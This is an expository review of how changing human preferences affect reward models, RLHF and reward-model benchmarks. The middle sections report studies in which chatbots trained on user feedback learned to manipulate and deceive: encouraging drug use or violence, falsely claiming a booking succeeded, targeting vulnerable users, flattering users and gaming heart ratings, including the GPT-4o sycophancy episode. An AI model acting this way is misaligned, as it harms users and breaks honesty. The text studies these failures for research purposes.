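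Optimizing for people's initial reward can also drive them away from the preferences it is meant to serve. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing poetry, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it and values each step at −10. Every step of poetry still counts as a success under the initial objective, so the assistant keeps encouraging him. The assistant gets no reward for changing his reward function, but it does so anyway because living as a poet makes him stop wanting to be one.

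### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible answers to the question of whose evaluation should count:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Similar existing method | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Recommenders trained for long-term engagement | Rewards changing people into higher scorers |
| Final reward | The person at the end, for every step | RLHF, if each token is a step | Ignores all earlier objections |
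| Initial reward | The person at the start | Inverse reinforcement learning | Lock-in, or influence like Derek's |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the system | Penalties for preference shifts in recommenders | Still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, with influence forbidden | None | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | Most deployed recommenders; RLHF, if each reply is a step | Rewards influence that pays immediately |
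| Privileged reward | One chosen version of the person | Methods that correct for cognitive biases | Someone must choose the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | None | Often allows only inaction |

Final reward is the most permissive towards influence. The system gains from converting Bob even if it acts only once, because the converted Bob judges the exposure and gives it a reward of 100.

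The last objective gets the second half of its name from *unambiguous desirability*. Write $EU_\theta(\pi)$ for the total reward that reward function $R_\theta$ expects from policy $\pi$. The system may use only policies for which

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta$$

Among these it picks one that can't be made better for one version of the person without making it worse for another. This permits some influence. If someone is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and every version of her agrees that staying stuck is worst, the system may push her towards either career. The rule also avoids comparing numbers between versions. Its weakness is that an objection from any one version rules out a policy, which in Bob's case leaves only inaction.

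There may be no general formula that fixes this. Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same rewards and transition probabilities as Bob's, in which an AI personal trainer can nudge a tired woman, Diana, to exercise. She resents the nudge while she is tired and is glad of it once she has energy. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana but not to convert Bob. A rule that uses only the rewards and transition probabilities can't treat the two cases differently. It would need further information, such as whether the system deceived the person or how the person feels about being influenced that way.

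Avoiding all influence isn't a good general aim either, since people use tutors and therapists in order to change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) takes up the same formal model and concludes that developers should govern influence responsibly instead of trying to guarantee neutrality. This advice is sensible but leaves open which changes are acceptable.

### Why changing the horizon isn't enough

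A system that plans only a few steps ahead can't carry out influence that takes longer, and it has less time to recover any reward it gives up to influence someone. This is why a system maximizing real-time reward doesn't influence Bob over two steps. Over long periods, even a change that sacrifices a lot of reward at first can increase the total. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a finite, deterministic model with one irreversible change of reward function. If the average reward per step after the change can exceed the best average without it, influence becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough. For example, a change that loses 1,000 points and then earns one extra point per step makes up the loss after 1,000 steps.

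Short horizons cause the opposite problem when influencing users increases reward immediately but does harm later. A clickbait headline gets a click now but makes the reader trust the site less. A recommender that optimizes only the next step chooses the clickbait, whereas one with a longer horizon takes the loss of trust into account. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is optimising. In 2016, YouTube chose each video separately but ranked the candidates by how long they were likely to keep the user watching in that session. If engineers keep retraining a predictor of session length on the sessions it produces, it learns which videos lead to long sessions given what the system tends to show next. Carroll and colleagues show that, with accurate enough predictions, this retraining converges on the same policy as explicit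 planning over the whole session.

Meta's character models are a possible example of the same effect in chatbots. Nie and colleagues trained each version to improve only the final reply in a fixed conversation, then compared it with the current version by users' engagement over one week. Unlike the training, this live test could favour a version for any effect that raised engagement within the week, including a change in users' tastes.

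### Does RLHF create this incentive?

Carroll and colleagues say that their comparison with RLHF depends on the simplifying assumptions that the system can infer a person's cognitive state from what it observes, that people in the same state change in the same way, and that the training data cover the states that occur in use. Which objective RLHF resembles also depends on what counts as a step. If each token is a step, RLHF resembles final reward, because the rater judges the response in the state that reading it has produced. The first interpretation requires every rater to start each comparison in the same state, and Carroll and colleagues admit that it stretches the idea of preference change. If each reply is a step, RLHF resembles myopic reward.

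Without these assumptions, the reward model learns a mixture of judgments from different people at different times. Carroll and colleagues treat this mixture as a privileged reward that, like the pooled estimates discussed earlier, may not belong to any possible person. They expect it would still reward some undesirable influence, but can't say which.

Ordinary RLHF also limits how the incentive can operate, because the reward model stays fixed while the language model trains against it. A chatbot's future users don't supply the reward, so it can't raise its training score by changing them, only by writing the kind of text that won raters over. The incentive to influence people therefore applies mainly to raters while they read. It becomes more direct when developers repeatedly train on feedback from the chatbot's own users.

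### Exploiting a weakness or changing a want

Because Carroll and colleagues include beliefs and moods in $\theta$, deceiving a rater counts as influence in their model, just as changing her tastes does. But the two have different implications for stationary preferences. Suppose a rater has always given higher marks to answers that flatter her. A model that learns to flatter her exploits a weakness she already had, and her judgments of a frozen pair of answers needn't change. If months of flattery make her want more of it, her judgments of that pair will drift. Evidence that training on feedback produces flattery is therefore not, by itself, evidence that preferences have changed.

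Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small safety-trained chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. There were four kinds of conversation:

| Conversation | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
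|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Supporting a harmful desire | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip | Hiding an error that the user couldn't see | To claim that the booking had succeeded |
| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | To agree with even extreme views |
| Advice on a risky first step, such as smoking | The user taking it and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |

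In the therapy and political conversations, the chatbot exploits an existing wish for approval, and in the booking conversation it exploits missing information. Only the advice conversation comes close to changing the user. The chatbot makes the user more likely to take a harmful action, and the user's good experience then raises later ratings. Williams and colleagues built that good experience into the simulation and call the set-up unrealistic. The simulation shows that training can find such a route to higher ratings if one exists, but not how often one exists in real conversations.

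The chatbot could also single out vulnerable users. When only 2 per cent of the simulated therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, it learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and treated the others appropriately. Averages can hide this, because even if its replies to that group went from entirely harmless to entirely harmful, the overall rate of harmful replies would rise by only 2 percentage points.

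The remedies Williams and colleagues tried were unreliable. Mixing in standard safety data had little effect on the harmful therapy replies, even when it made up 75 per cent of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped. In the booking conversations, this filtering stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather.

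These experiments don't test the prediction that long horizons make it rewarding to influence users. Most of the results come from conversations of one or two turns. In runs of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the chatbot was not much more harmful than before.

#### Feedback from real users

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of Meta AI's messages users would mark with a heart. They then gave this prediction some weight in training alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. In a randomised live test, a small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7 per cent and a larger one by 28 per cent. Users put hearts on only about 0.1 per cent of messages, so the larger increase is about three more hearts per 10,000 messages. The helpfulness and safety scores fell.

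Strong optimisation for hearts also led the chatbot to add lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Users already had a habit of giving a heart when they ended a conversation warmly, and the chatbot learned to exploit it by imitating such endings. Some of the extra hearts may also reflect real enjoyment, since the chatbot's tone became more cheerful.

#### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting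 sycophancy.

Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because its standard evaluations looked good and the users in a small trial seemed to like it. None of the launch evaluations specifically measured sycophancy. The trial wasn't an independent check, because it relied partly on the same kind of user approval that had helped cause the problem.

A few days is very little time for users' tastes to change, and OpenAI's explanation doesn't require that they did. Some users already rated agreeable answers highly, and training gave those ratings more influence. The case is good evidence that a widely used chatbot can exploit its users' approval, but not of induced preference drift.

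OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which announced the rollback, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help with flattery that people enjoy at first and later resent, much as a longer horizon helps with clickbait. But if people come to like the flattery, a measure of long-term satisfaction will score it as a success.

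#### Ratings of disempowering conversations

Sharma and colleagues found higher ratings for potentially distorting Claude conversations, including those where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. But ratings were well below average where users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude drafted and soon regretting it.

This difference fits the main objection to final reward. Someone who now believes a conspiracy theory may see nothing wrong with the conversation that persuaded her, while someone who regrets sending a message can see the harm and mark the conversation down. But the evidence concerns changed beliefs and regretted actions, not changed wants. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated different replies, so people who seek validation may simply give more thumbs-up.

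Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would encourage such replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used a standard reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to select the best. Selecting from more answers did not make disempowering ones much more or less common. On these artificial prompts, the reward model lacked the bias toward disempowering answers that the raw thumbs-up ratings would suggest, but it also did little to discourage them.

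## Can a benchmark with fixed answers judge a reward model?

Developers often choose a reward model by its score on a benchmark, a stored set of test items with known answers. Each item contains a prompt, a *chosen* response and one or more *rejected* ones. The reward model gets an item right if it scores the chosen response highest, and its accuracy is the share of items it gets right. Researchers also compare reward models with a gold reward, or use each one to train a language model and test the result. Stored answers and gold rewards stay the same, so a reward model can still score well against them after people's preferences have changed.

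### Current scores

RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues released in 2024, was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) called it no longer relevant for the best models, partly because they had little room left to improve on it. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test with 1,865 prompts. On most items, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25 per cent instead of 50.

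The highest score Malik and colleagues list is 84.1 per cent, for a version of Skywork-Reward-V2, the reward model used in the Rufus-Air recipe. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports the same score, as we would expect when neither the model's weights nor the stored answers have changed. Scores on some other tests are higher. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) lists 95.0 on the original RewardBench. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports 96.0 for another version of Skywork-Reward-V2 on RM-Bench, a test in which the rejected responses contain inserted errors.

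Accuracy is much lower when the stored answers are individual people's preferences. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, collected 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena for the PPE benchmark. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, used a range of language models as judges, and each agreed with 60 to 70 per cent of these votes. Individual votes are noisy, so even a perfect estimate of people's preferences would match well short of 100 per cent of them.

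Google's Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro on RewardBench 2, but it agreed with fewer of the votes (62.7 per cent, compared with 69.8). We can't tell from the score alone whether the newer model is a worse judge of people's tastes or disagrees with votes that were careless or are now out of date.

### Does a high score predict a better chatbot?

Frick and colleagues ran the most direct test. They had nine popular reward models label responses for direct preference optimization, trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set of labels, and let Chatbot Arena visitors compare the models' responses blind. After 12,190 votes, five of the copies were ahead of the original model and four were slightly behind it. The reward models' PPE scores had a correlation of 0.77 with these results, while their RewardBench scores had a negative correlation.

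This test measured the reward models against people's preferences at the time, but it was so expensive that it covered only nine models. The PPE votes and the test votes also came from the same website in the same year. The high correlation therefore doesn't show how long old votes remain a good guide to people's preferences.

Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven task sets. The models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their picks. Six of the task sets covered subjects such as mathematics, code and factual questions, so this is mainly evidence about problem-solving. The scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning less well. Reward models with scores from 50 to 69 produced similarly good language models, and some high scorers did badly because they were built on a different base model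 from the language model being trained.

Accuracy may predict training results poorly because it counts every mistake equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that scoring a response wrongly hardly matters if the language model almost never writes it. Scoring a common but mediocre response too low can even help, because it can stop the language model from settling on that response. A measure that ignored some harmless mistakes usually predicted results better than accuracy did, but its correlation with improvement across 13 reward models was still below 0.4, and sometimes negative.

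Lai and colleagues compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose scores on three benchmarks differed by at most 0.6 points. A language model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, whereas one trained with RRM-32B got much worse. RRM-32B had more often picked the right response for a poor reason. A judge might, for example, choose a comforting reply because it has bullet points. This also matters when preferences drift, because a stored label doesn't record why someone made a choice. If people tire of bullet points, a judge that relies on them will misjudge responses, even if it agreed with every stored label.

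### The gold-reward design

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted to measure how soon overoptimisation sets in. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels.

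In one set of tests, a language model wrote $n$ responses and a small reward model picked the best. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the picked responses and the language model's usual ones. The gold reward followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the small reward model. Picking from more responses raises the gold reward until $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, after which it falls. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then checked that it held up to $n = 60{,}000$. Few teams could afford to have people judge that many responses, but a gold model can do so cheaply, and anyone with the same model can repeat the experiment.

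The design also gives a known truth. If the gold reward falls while the small reward model's score rises, the small model must be wrong, because the standard hasn't changed. But the same fixed standard excludes three problems that occur with people:

- **Stale labels.** The gold model would label every pair the same way years later.
- **Judges changed by the model.** A person may come to like headed lists after reading thousands of them, but the gold model's weights don't change.
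- **Disagreement about whose judgment counts.** There is one judge, so its score is correct by definition.

Gao and colleagues' gold model came from the InstructGPT project, so its scores reflected labels that OpenAI had collected by early 2022. Later studies kept the design. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the others because human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture fully. The larger size imitates the complexity of preferences but not how they change. Even the four-round experiment by Wolf and colleagues used the same gold reward throughout.

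### Which stored answers can go out of date?

RewardBench 2 contains both answers that should last and answers that may not:

| Section | Items | What counts as correct | Could the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 183 | The right result | No |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Obeying a rule that a program can check | No |
| Factuality | 475 | No factual errors | Only if the facts do |
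| Focus | 495 | Answering the question asked | Unlikely |
| Ties | 102 | Ranking every valid answer above every invalid one | Unlikely |
| Safety | 450 | Not complying with an unsuitable request | Yes |

Each safety item has one response that refuses the request and three that comply. Malik and colleagues tried to avoid cases where users might disagree about what a model should do. If people nonetheless came to see some of these refusals as overcautious, the outdated labels would all err toward refusal.

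The benchmark mostly avoids questions of taste, partly because Malik and colleagues considered preference labels too subjective. This should help it stay valid for longer, but a high score is weak evidence of how well a reward model judges tone, length or warmth, where preferences seem more likely to drift.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested such qualities directly by rewriting responses to be longer, vaguer, more flattering, more technical or more list-like, and asking three people to judge each pair. Across the five qualities, reward models disagreed with the majority 39.4 per cent of the time. Retraining on examples that countered these tendencies cut the figure to 32.5 per cent but left RewardBench scores about the same. So a reward model's treatment of style can change noticeably without much effect on its benchmark score.

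Bharadwaj and colleagues trace the disagreement partly to the training data. When only one response in a pair used a list, the original annotators chose the one with the list 65.5 per cent of the time. The reward models may have exaggerated this preference, or people may have changed their minds since then. Asking people to judge the old pairs again would help distinguish between these explanations.

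### When a tenth of the labels have reversed

Suppose a benchmark stores 1,000 pairs with the response that most people preferred in 2024. By 2026, the majority has switched sides on 100 of them. One reward model matches current preferences perfectly, and another matches the 2024 preferences perfectly:

| Reward model | Score on stored labels | Agreement with current majorities |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 90% | 100% |
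| Stale | 100% | 90% |

A developer who trusts the benchmark would choose the stale model. A reward model can score above 90 per cent only by matching some outdated labels, so raising the score beyond that point makes the model less current.

Reward models also make ordinary mistakes. If one agrees with the current majority on a share $a$ of the pairs, a share $\rho$ of the labels has reversed, and its mistakes are unrelated to the reversals, its score on the stored labels is

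$$a(1-\rho) + (1-a)\rho$$

With $a = 0.9$ and $\rho = 0.1$, this gives 82 per cent. The developer sees an error rate of 18 per cent, but in half of those errors the model is right about current preferences and the stored label is out of date.

Nobody has shown that any of the 450 safety labels in RewardBench 2 have reversed. If a tenth of them had, and labels in the other sections were unaffected, a model that matched current preferences perfectly would score 90 on safety, and its average over the six sections would fall by only 1.7 points. The model with the best overall score got 96.7 on safety, so it would have matched at least two thirds of the outdated labels.

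Preferences can also drift without affecting accuracy. If the share of people who prefer a short answer falls from 69 to 55 per cent, the reward gap falls from 0.8 to 0.2, but the stored majority label is still right, so a reward model that still predicts 0.8 is marked correct.

### Checking and updating the answers

The simplest remedy is to date every label and ask new people to judge a sample of the old pairs. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports a small check of this kind. Three annotators judged each of the 50 RewardBench items that the top ten models had most often got wrong, and the majority judgment matched the stored answer on 98 per cent of them. These items were a sensible choice because good reward models that reflected newer preferences would get outdated items wrong. But the annotators were all doctoral students in natural language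 processing, and RewardBench was only about a year old.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) lists 15 suspect items from RewardBench's chat section. In one, the prompt asks for a brief description, but the longer response is labelled the winner. For these items, RewardBench's creators took responses from two models, labelled the response from the generally more successful model as the winner, and checked the ranking by hand. A questionable label may therefore have been wrong from the start rather than become outdated, and only a record of the original judgments could show which.

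Relabelling also requires a baseline for how often labels differ by chance. If each rater has an 80 per cent chance of picking the more popular response, the majority votes of two separate groups of three raters will disagree on about 19 per cent of pairs even if preferences have not drifted. A benchmark's creators could measure this disagreement by collecting two independent sets of labels at the start.

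Another remedy is to test reward models on labels from later periods. Nie and colleagues did this for Meta's character models, and put the date of the latest training data in each reward model's name. Keswani and colleagues did it for individual people in the kidney study. Frick and colleagues point out that they could repeat their Chatbot Arena collection at any time to reflect changes in preferences. However, new prompts and responses could lower the scores as well as changed preferences, as with any split by date.

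Simulated judges can change on a known schedule, as they did in the tests by Son and colleagues. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy also simulated gradual change, moving 75 per cent of users towards the reverse of their original ratings over three passes through the data. Their system, PEARL, did worse during the change but ended 3.6 points ahead of one that always picked the response with the highest predicted rating. These experiments compared learning methods, but simulated change could also be used to test finished reward models. Researchers could publish a benchmark with a series of gold rewards, one for each period, so that everyone tested against the same drift and knew the correct reward at every date. The gold reward could also move towards whatever the model writes, to simulate the model's influence on preferences, though researchers would still have to choose how fast.

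No reward-model benchmark published in 2025 or 2026 appears to test preference changes tied to specific dates. *HorizonBench* (2026) comes closest. It simulates users whose preferences change over a six-month calendar of conversations, and includes the old preference as a tempting wrong answer. But it tests whether an assistant, rather than a reward model, tracks one user's changes. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) still measures accuracy on stored pairs.

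*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) accounts for differences between users' preferences, but not for changes in those preferences over time. Each pair has one response that meets a particular user's stated needs and one that ignores them. The best model scored 75.94 per cent in its strongest subject area without seeing anything about the user. Part of that score probably reflects general quality, since human raters also found the responses that met the user's needs more helpful overall. Ma and colleagues report that their benchmark predicts training results better than earlier personalised ones, but the rank correlation was only 0.37 across six reward models. With so few models, it would need to be about 0.89 to be statistically significant.

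### The case for keeping a fixed test

Measuring progress over time requires a fixed test. Leading reward models scored 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench because the test was harder, not because the models had become worse. If a benchmark's prompts, responses and labels changed every year, a higher score could come from either a better reward model or an easier test. For code and mathematics, where correct answers should last, there is little reason to replace old items unless they have leaked into training data. This has happened with RewardBench. Skywork removed 4,957 pairs from the training data for an earlier reward model because they overlapped with the benchmark's prompts.

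For matters of taste, a benchmark can keep its prompts and responses but add a new set of labels each year. Suppose a reward model scores 85 per cent on the 2024 labels and 80 per cent on the 2026 labels for the same pairs of responses. If the labels are equally noisy in both years, the model fits the older preferences better. Researchers can still use the 2024 score to compare the model with earlier reward models, much as they could use frozen models on Chatbot Arena to compare votes from different months.

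## When is the assumption harmless?

Treating preferences as fixed does no harm when it leads to the same decisions as a model that allows for change. Pooling three years of judgments will rarely cause errors if they are about whether a sorting program works, but it might if they are about a chatbot's warmth. The risk depends on how fast preferences change, what the labels record, and how much the AI system influences the labelers.

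### How much drift can pooling tolerate?

Suppose a developer has $n$ new labels and $m$ old ones on the same pair of answers, and wants to know the current win rate $p$. The new labels alone give an unbiased estimate with variance $p(1-p)/n$. Pooling lowers the variance to about $p(1-p)/(n+m)$, but if the old win rate differed by $\delta$, it adds a bias of $m\delta/(n+m)$. Pooling has the smaller mean squared error when

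$$\left(\frac{m}{n+m}\right)^2\delta^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n+m} < \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

which simplifies to

$$|\delta| < \sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac1n+\frac1m\right)}$$

The large-sample errors that Martin and Pardo (2012), in *Preliminary Test Estimators and Phi-divergence Measures in Pooling Binomial Data*, derive for the two estimates imply the same rule. With 100 new labels, 900 old ones and a near-even pair, the limit is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.0111} = 0.053$, or 5.3 percentage points. The typical (root mean squared) errors are:

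| Shift in win rate | Error, new labels only | Error, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 5.0 points | 1.6 points |
| 3 points | 5.0 points | 3.1 points |
| 5.3 points | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 10 points | 5.0 points | 9.1 points |

Adding old labels barely changes the limit, which is still 5 points even with an unlimited number of them. Adding new labels lowers it. With 1,000 new labels and 9,000 old ones, pooling helps only if the shift is under 1.7 points.

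A pooled estimate can be the more accurate one and still lead to far too much confidence. Suppose people are now evenly split but used to choose the first answer 55 per cent of the time. That shift is within the limit, but a standard significance test on the 1,000 pooled labels would show a preference for the first answer about four times in five.

Medical researchers run the same risk when they add patients from earlier trials to a control group. In simulations in *Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes*, pooling raised statistical power by 11.2 per cent when the trials were alike. When the trials differed, the false-positive rate was between 7.2 and 42.2 per cent instead of the intended 5 per cent.

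One compromise is to test for a difference first and pool only if the test finds none. *On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* describes this "test-then-pool" approach in medicine, and Martin and Pardo study a version for proportions. The usual 5 per cent test allows pooling too readily. The break-even shift equals one standard error of the difference between the old and new rates, but the test rules out pooling only when the observed difference reaches 1.96 standard errors. In the example, it would miss a 5.3-point shift 83 per cent of the time and a 10-point shift about half the time. Researchers who have little trust in the older data can choose a stricter rule for pooling.

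### Labels collected faster than preferences change

Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, describe the general trade-off. If a learner uses the latest $r$ observations and the distribution moves by at most $\Delta$ between observations, the error is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\nu}{r}} + r\Delta$$

where $\nu$ measures how complex the class of models is. The first term is noise and the second is drift. If preferences drift eight times more slowly, the best window is four times as long and the bound on the error halves. A more complex model needs more data to control the noise, so the same rate of drift does it more harm.

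Earlier methods required the learner to know $\Delta$ in advance. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm starts with the latest observation and keeps doubling the window until the estimates from $r$ and $2r$ observations differ by more than noise would explain. They prove that its error is within a constant factor of what the best window guarantees, with almost no penalty if there is no drift. The proof assumes independent observations, but labels are not independent when a few raters each supply many of them. The algorithm's constants are also conservative, so it might miss a substantial shift in a small dataset.

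*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) applies a simpler version of the idea to people who score an agent's behaviour in real time. Their scoring drifts over a session but stays fairly consistent over short intervals, so the method turns scores into comparisons only within a short moving window. Ten scored stretches of behaviour give 45 pairs, and differences below 5 per cent of the scoring range count as no preference. This removes most of the effect of a slow change in standards. However, the reward model still pools comparisons from the whole session, so it would average over any change in which behaviour the person prefers.

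### Comparisons and stable rankings

When raters' standards rise equally for all models, the change cancels out of comparisons between them, which fits the flat rankings on Chatbot Arena in 2024. But rising standards can hide progress in absolute ratings. Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model on the site in August 2024 would score about 78 per cent against an average model from May 2023. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes, which rate the answers in absolute terms, was 19.4 per cent in May 2023 and 20.6 per cent in August 2024.

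Some decisions depend only on the order of the rewards. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that a reward model can get every preference probability wrong and still choose the best of several responses if it ranks them correctly.

RLHF training is more sensitive, because it also uses the size of the gap. In the earlier case, the short answer's lead shrank from 0.8 to 0.2, but most people still preferred it. With the penalty $\beta$ at 0.1, the old gap multiplies the odds of the short answer by about 3,000, while the current gap would multiply them by about 7. Training on the old reward model therefore moves the chatbot in the right direction but much too far.

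When a preference does reverse, pooling can still get the ranking right. Suppose people now choose an answer with probability $q$ and used to choose it with probability $1-q$. If old labels make up a share $w$ of the data, the pooled win rate satisfies

$$\bar p - \tfrac12 = (1-2w)\left(q-\tfrac12\right)$$

Given enough labels, the pooled ranking is therefore correct whenever fewer than half of the labels are old, however strong the preference. But the fitted gap is smaller than the true gap. With 40 per cent old labels and a true gap of 2, the fitted gap is 0.31.

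The limit of one half applies only to symmetric reversals. If 88 per cent of people used to reject an answer that 60 per cent now prefer, old labels must make up less than 21 per cent of the data. A developer who gives old labels less weight can apply the same rule to their share of the total weight.

### How wrong can the model of the person be?

A developer who ignores drift uses a slightly wrong model of how people's choices reflect their current preferences. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies how much errors in the human model distort the inferred reward. It measures this error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between a person's true action probabilities and the assumed ones.

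In the worst case, a tiny error in the model of a person's behaviour can ruin the inference. Adapting one of their examples, suppose a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and high numbers earn more if a parameter $\theta$ is near 1, while low numbers earn more if it is near 0. She picks 0.9. An observer who assumes Boltzmann-rational choices infers that $\theta$ is near 1. But suppose that when $\theta$ is near 0, she is actually a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number in a tiny interval around 0.9. If the interval is narrow enough, this quirk hardly changes her overall behaviour, yet it makes her choice strong evidence that low numbers earn more.

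Hong and colleagues prove that for any dataset of continuous actions and any assumed model of human behavior, there is a possible person for whom a small error in the model causes a large error in the inferred reward. The model's error can be arbitrarily small while the squared error in the reward parameters exceeds half its largest possible value. They consider this case unlikely in practice because their construction makes the person deviate from the model exactly on the actions in the dataset.

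They also prove a more encouraging result. Let $\theta^*$ be the reward parameters that the true human model would yield, $\tilde\theta$ the ones inferred with the assumed model, and $D$ the average divergence between the two models in the situations the person encounters. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

if the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards by at least $c$. Roughly, this requires that someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla when the reward of chocolate rises. Many natural biases satisfy the condition, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates it.

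For a single pair under the Bradley-Terry model, the curvature is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for an evenly split pair but only about 0.02 when 98 per cent of people agree. Small drifts in preference therefore distort the reward most where people are nearly unanimous. A change from 50 to 51 per cent moves the fitted reward gap by 0.04, while a change from 98 to 99 per cent moves it by 0.70.

Experiments by Hong and colleagues support the encouraging result. The researchers simulated demonstrators who misjudged the physics of a grid world or a Lunar Lander game, overvalued immediate rewards, or were still learning. Small errors in the assumed model of the human led to small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers also recorded ten people playing the lander game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash. As the assumed model was made more like these players, the inferred reward became more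 accurate, with no sudden failures. But the unknown reward in these experiments was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, and it never changed, so the results are better evidence about small modelling mistakes in general than about drift.

Larger mistakes can do serious damage. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality impaired inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because she can't see a better one further away. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the distant reward isn't much better.

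### When the model has little influence

Induced drift matters less if people's choices respond only weakly to the model. Retraining then tends to settle, and the performatively stable model is close to the one with the lowest loss on the data it induces. Perdomo and colleagues prove this using two quantities introduced earlier, $\varepsilon$ for how far the data move when the model does and $\gamma$ for the minimum curvature of the loss. Let $L$ be the most the loss can change when the data move by one unit, and $d$ the distance between the stable and optimal models.

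On the stable model's own data, switching to the optimal model raises the loss by at least $\gamma d^2/2$, because the stable model is the best fit there. Deploying the optimal model then moves the data by at most $\varepsilon d$, which can lower the loss by at most $L\varepsilon d$. The optimal model has to do at least as well overall, so the reduction must cover the increase:

$$\frac{\gamma d^2}{2} \le L\varepsilon d \quad\Rightarrow\quad d \le \frac{2L\varepsilon}{\gamma}$$

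In the earlier example of predicting choices between answers, the stable model predicted 75 per cent and the optimal one 83 per cent when $\varepsilon$ was 0.2. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, they predict 70.4 and 70.8 per cent, both close to the 70 per cent who would have chosen the answer without influence.

That last comparison matters more for people's preferences, and it requires people to have wants of their own that limit the model's effect. In the headings example, users who want 1 unit plus 0.05 times what the model shows end up wanting 1.05 units. But if the users who began with no preference between lists and paragraphs adapted more slowly, the more common format would still displace the other, though it would take longer.

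Cyffers, Atif and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift*, agree that developers needn't model the effect if it is small enough, but warn that it isn't always that small in real applications. The strength of the effect probably also varies by subject. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorted beliefs in fewer than one in a thousand Claude conversations, but the potential for distortion was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. This suggests that assuming weak influence is safer for coding help than for marriage advice.

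### Do written principles and checkable rewards avoid the problem?

Developers can avoid some preference labels by using a program to check answers. A program that checks a calculation will return the same result in 2024 and 2026. Nie and colleagues contrast such verifiable rewards with the ambiguous, subjective aims of social chatbots. Even for code, though, passing a test doesn't show how many comments users want or how long an explanation should be. Developers also have to decide which tasks to include and how to weigh correctness against clarity, and those decisions reflect preferences at a particular time.

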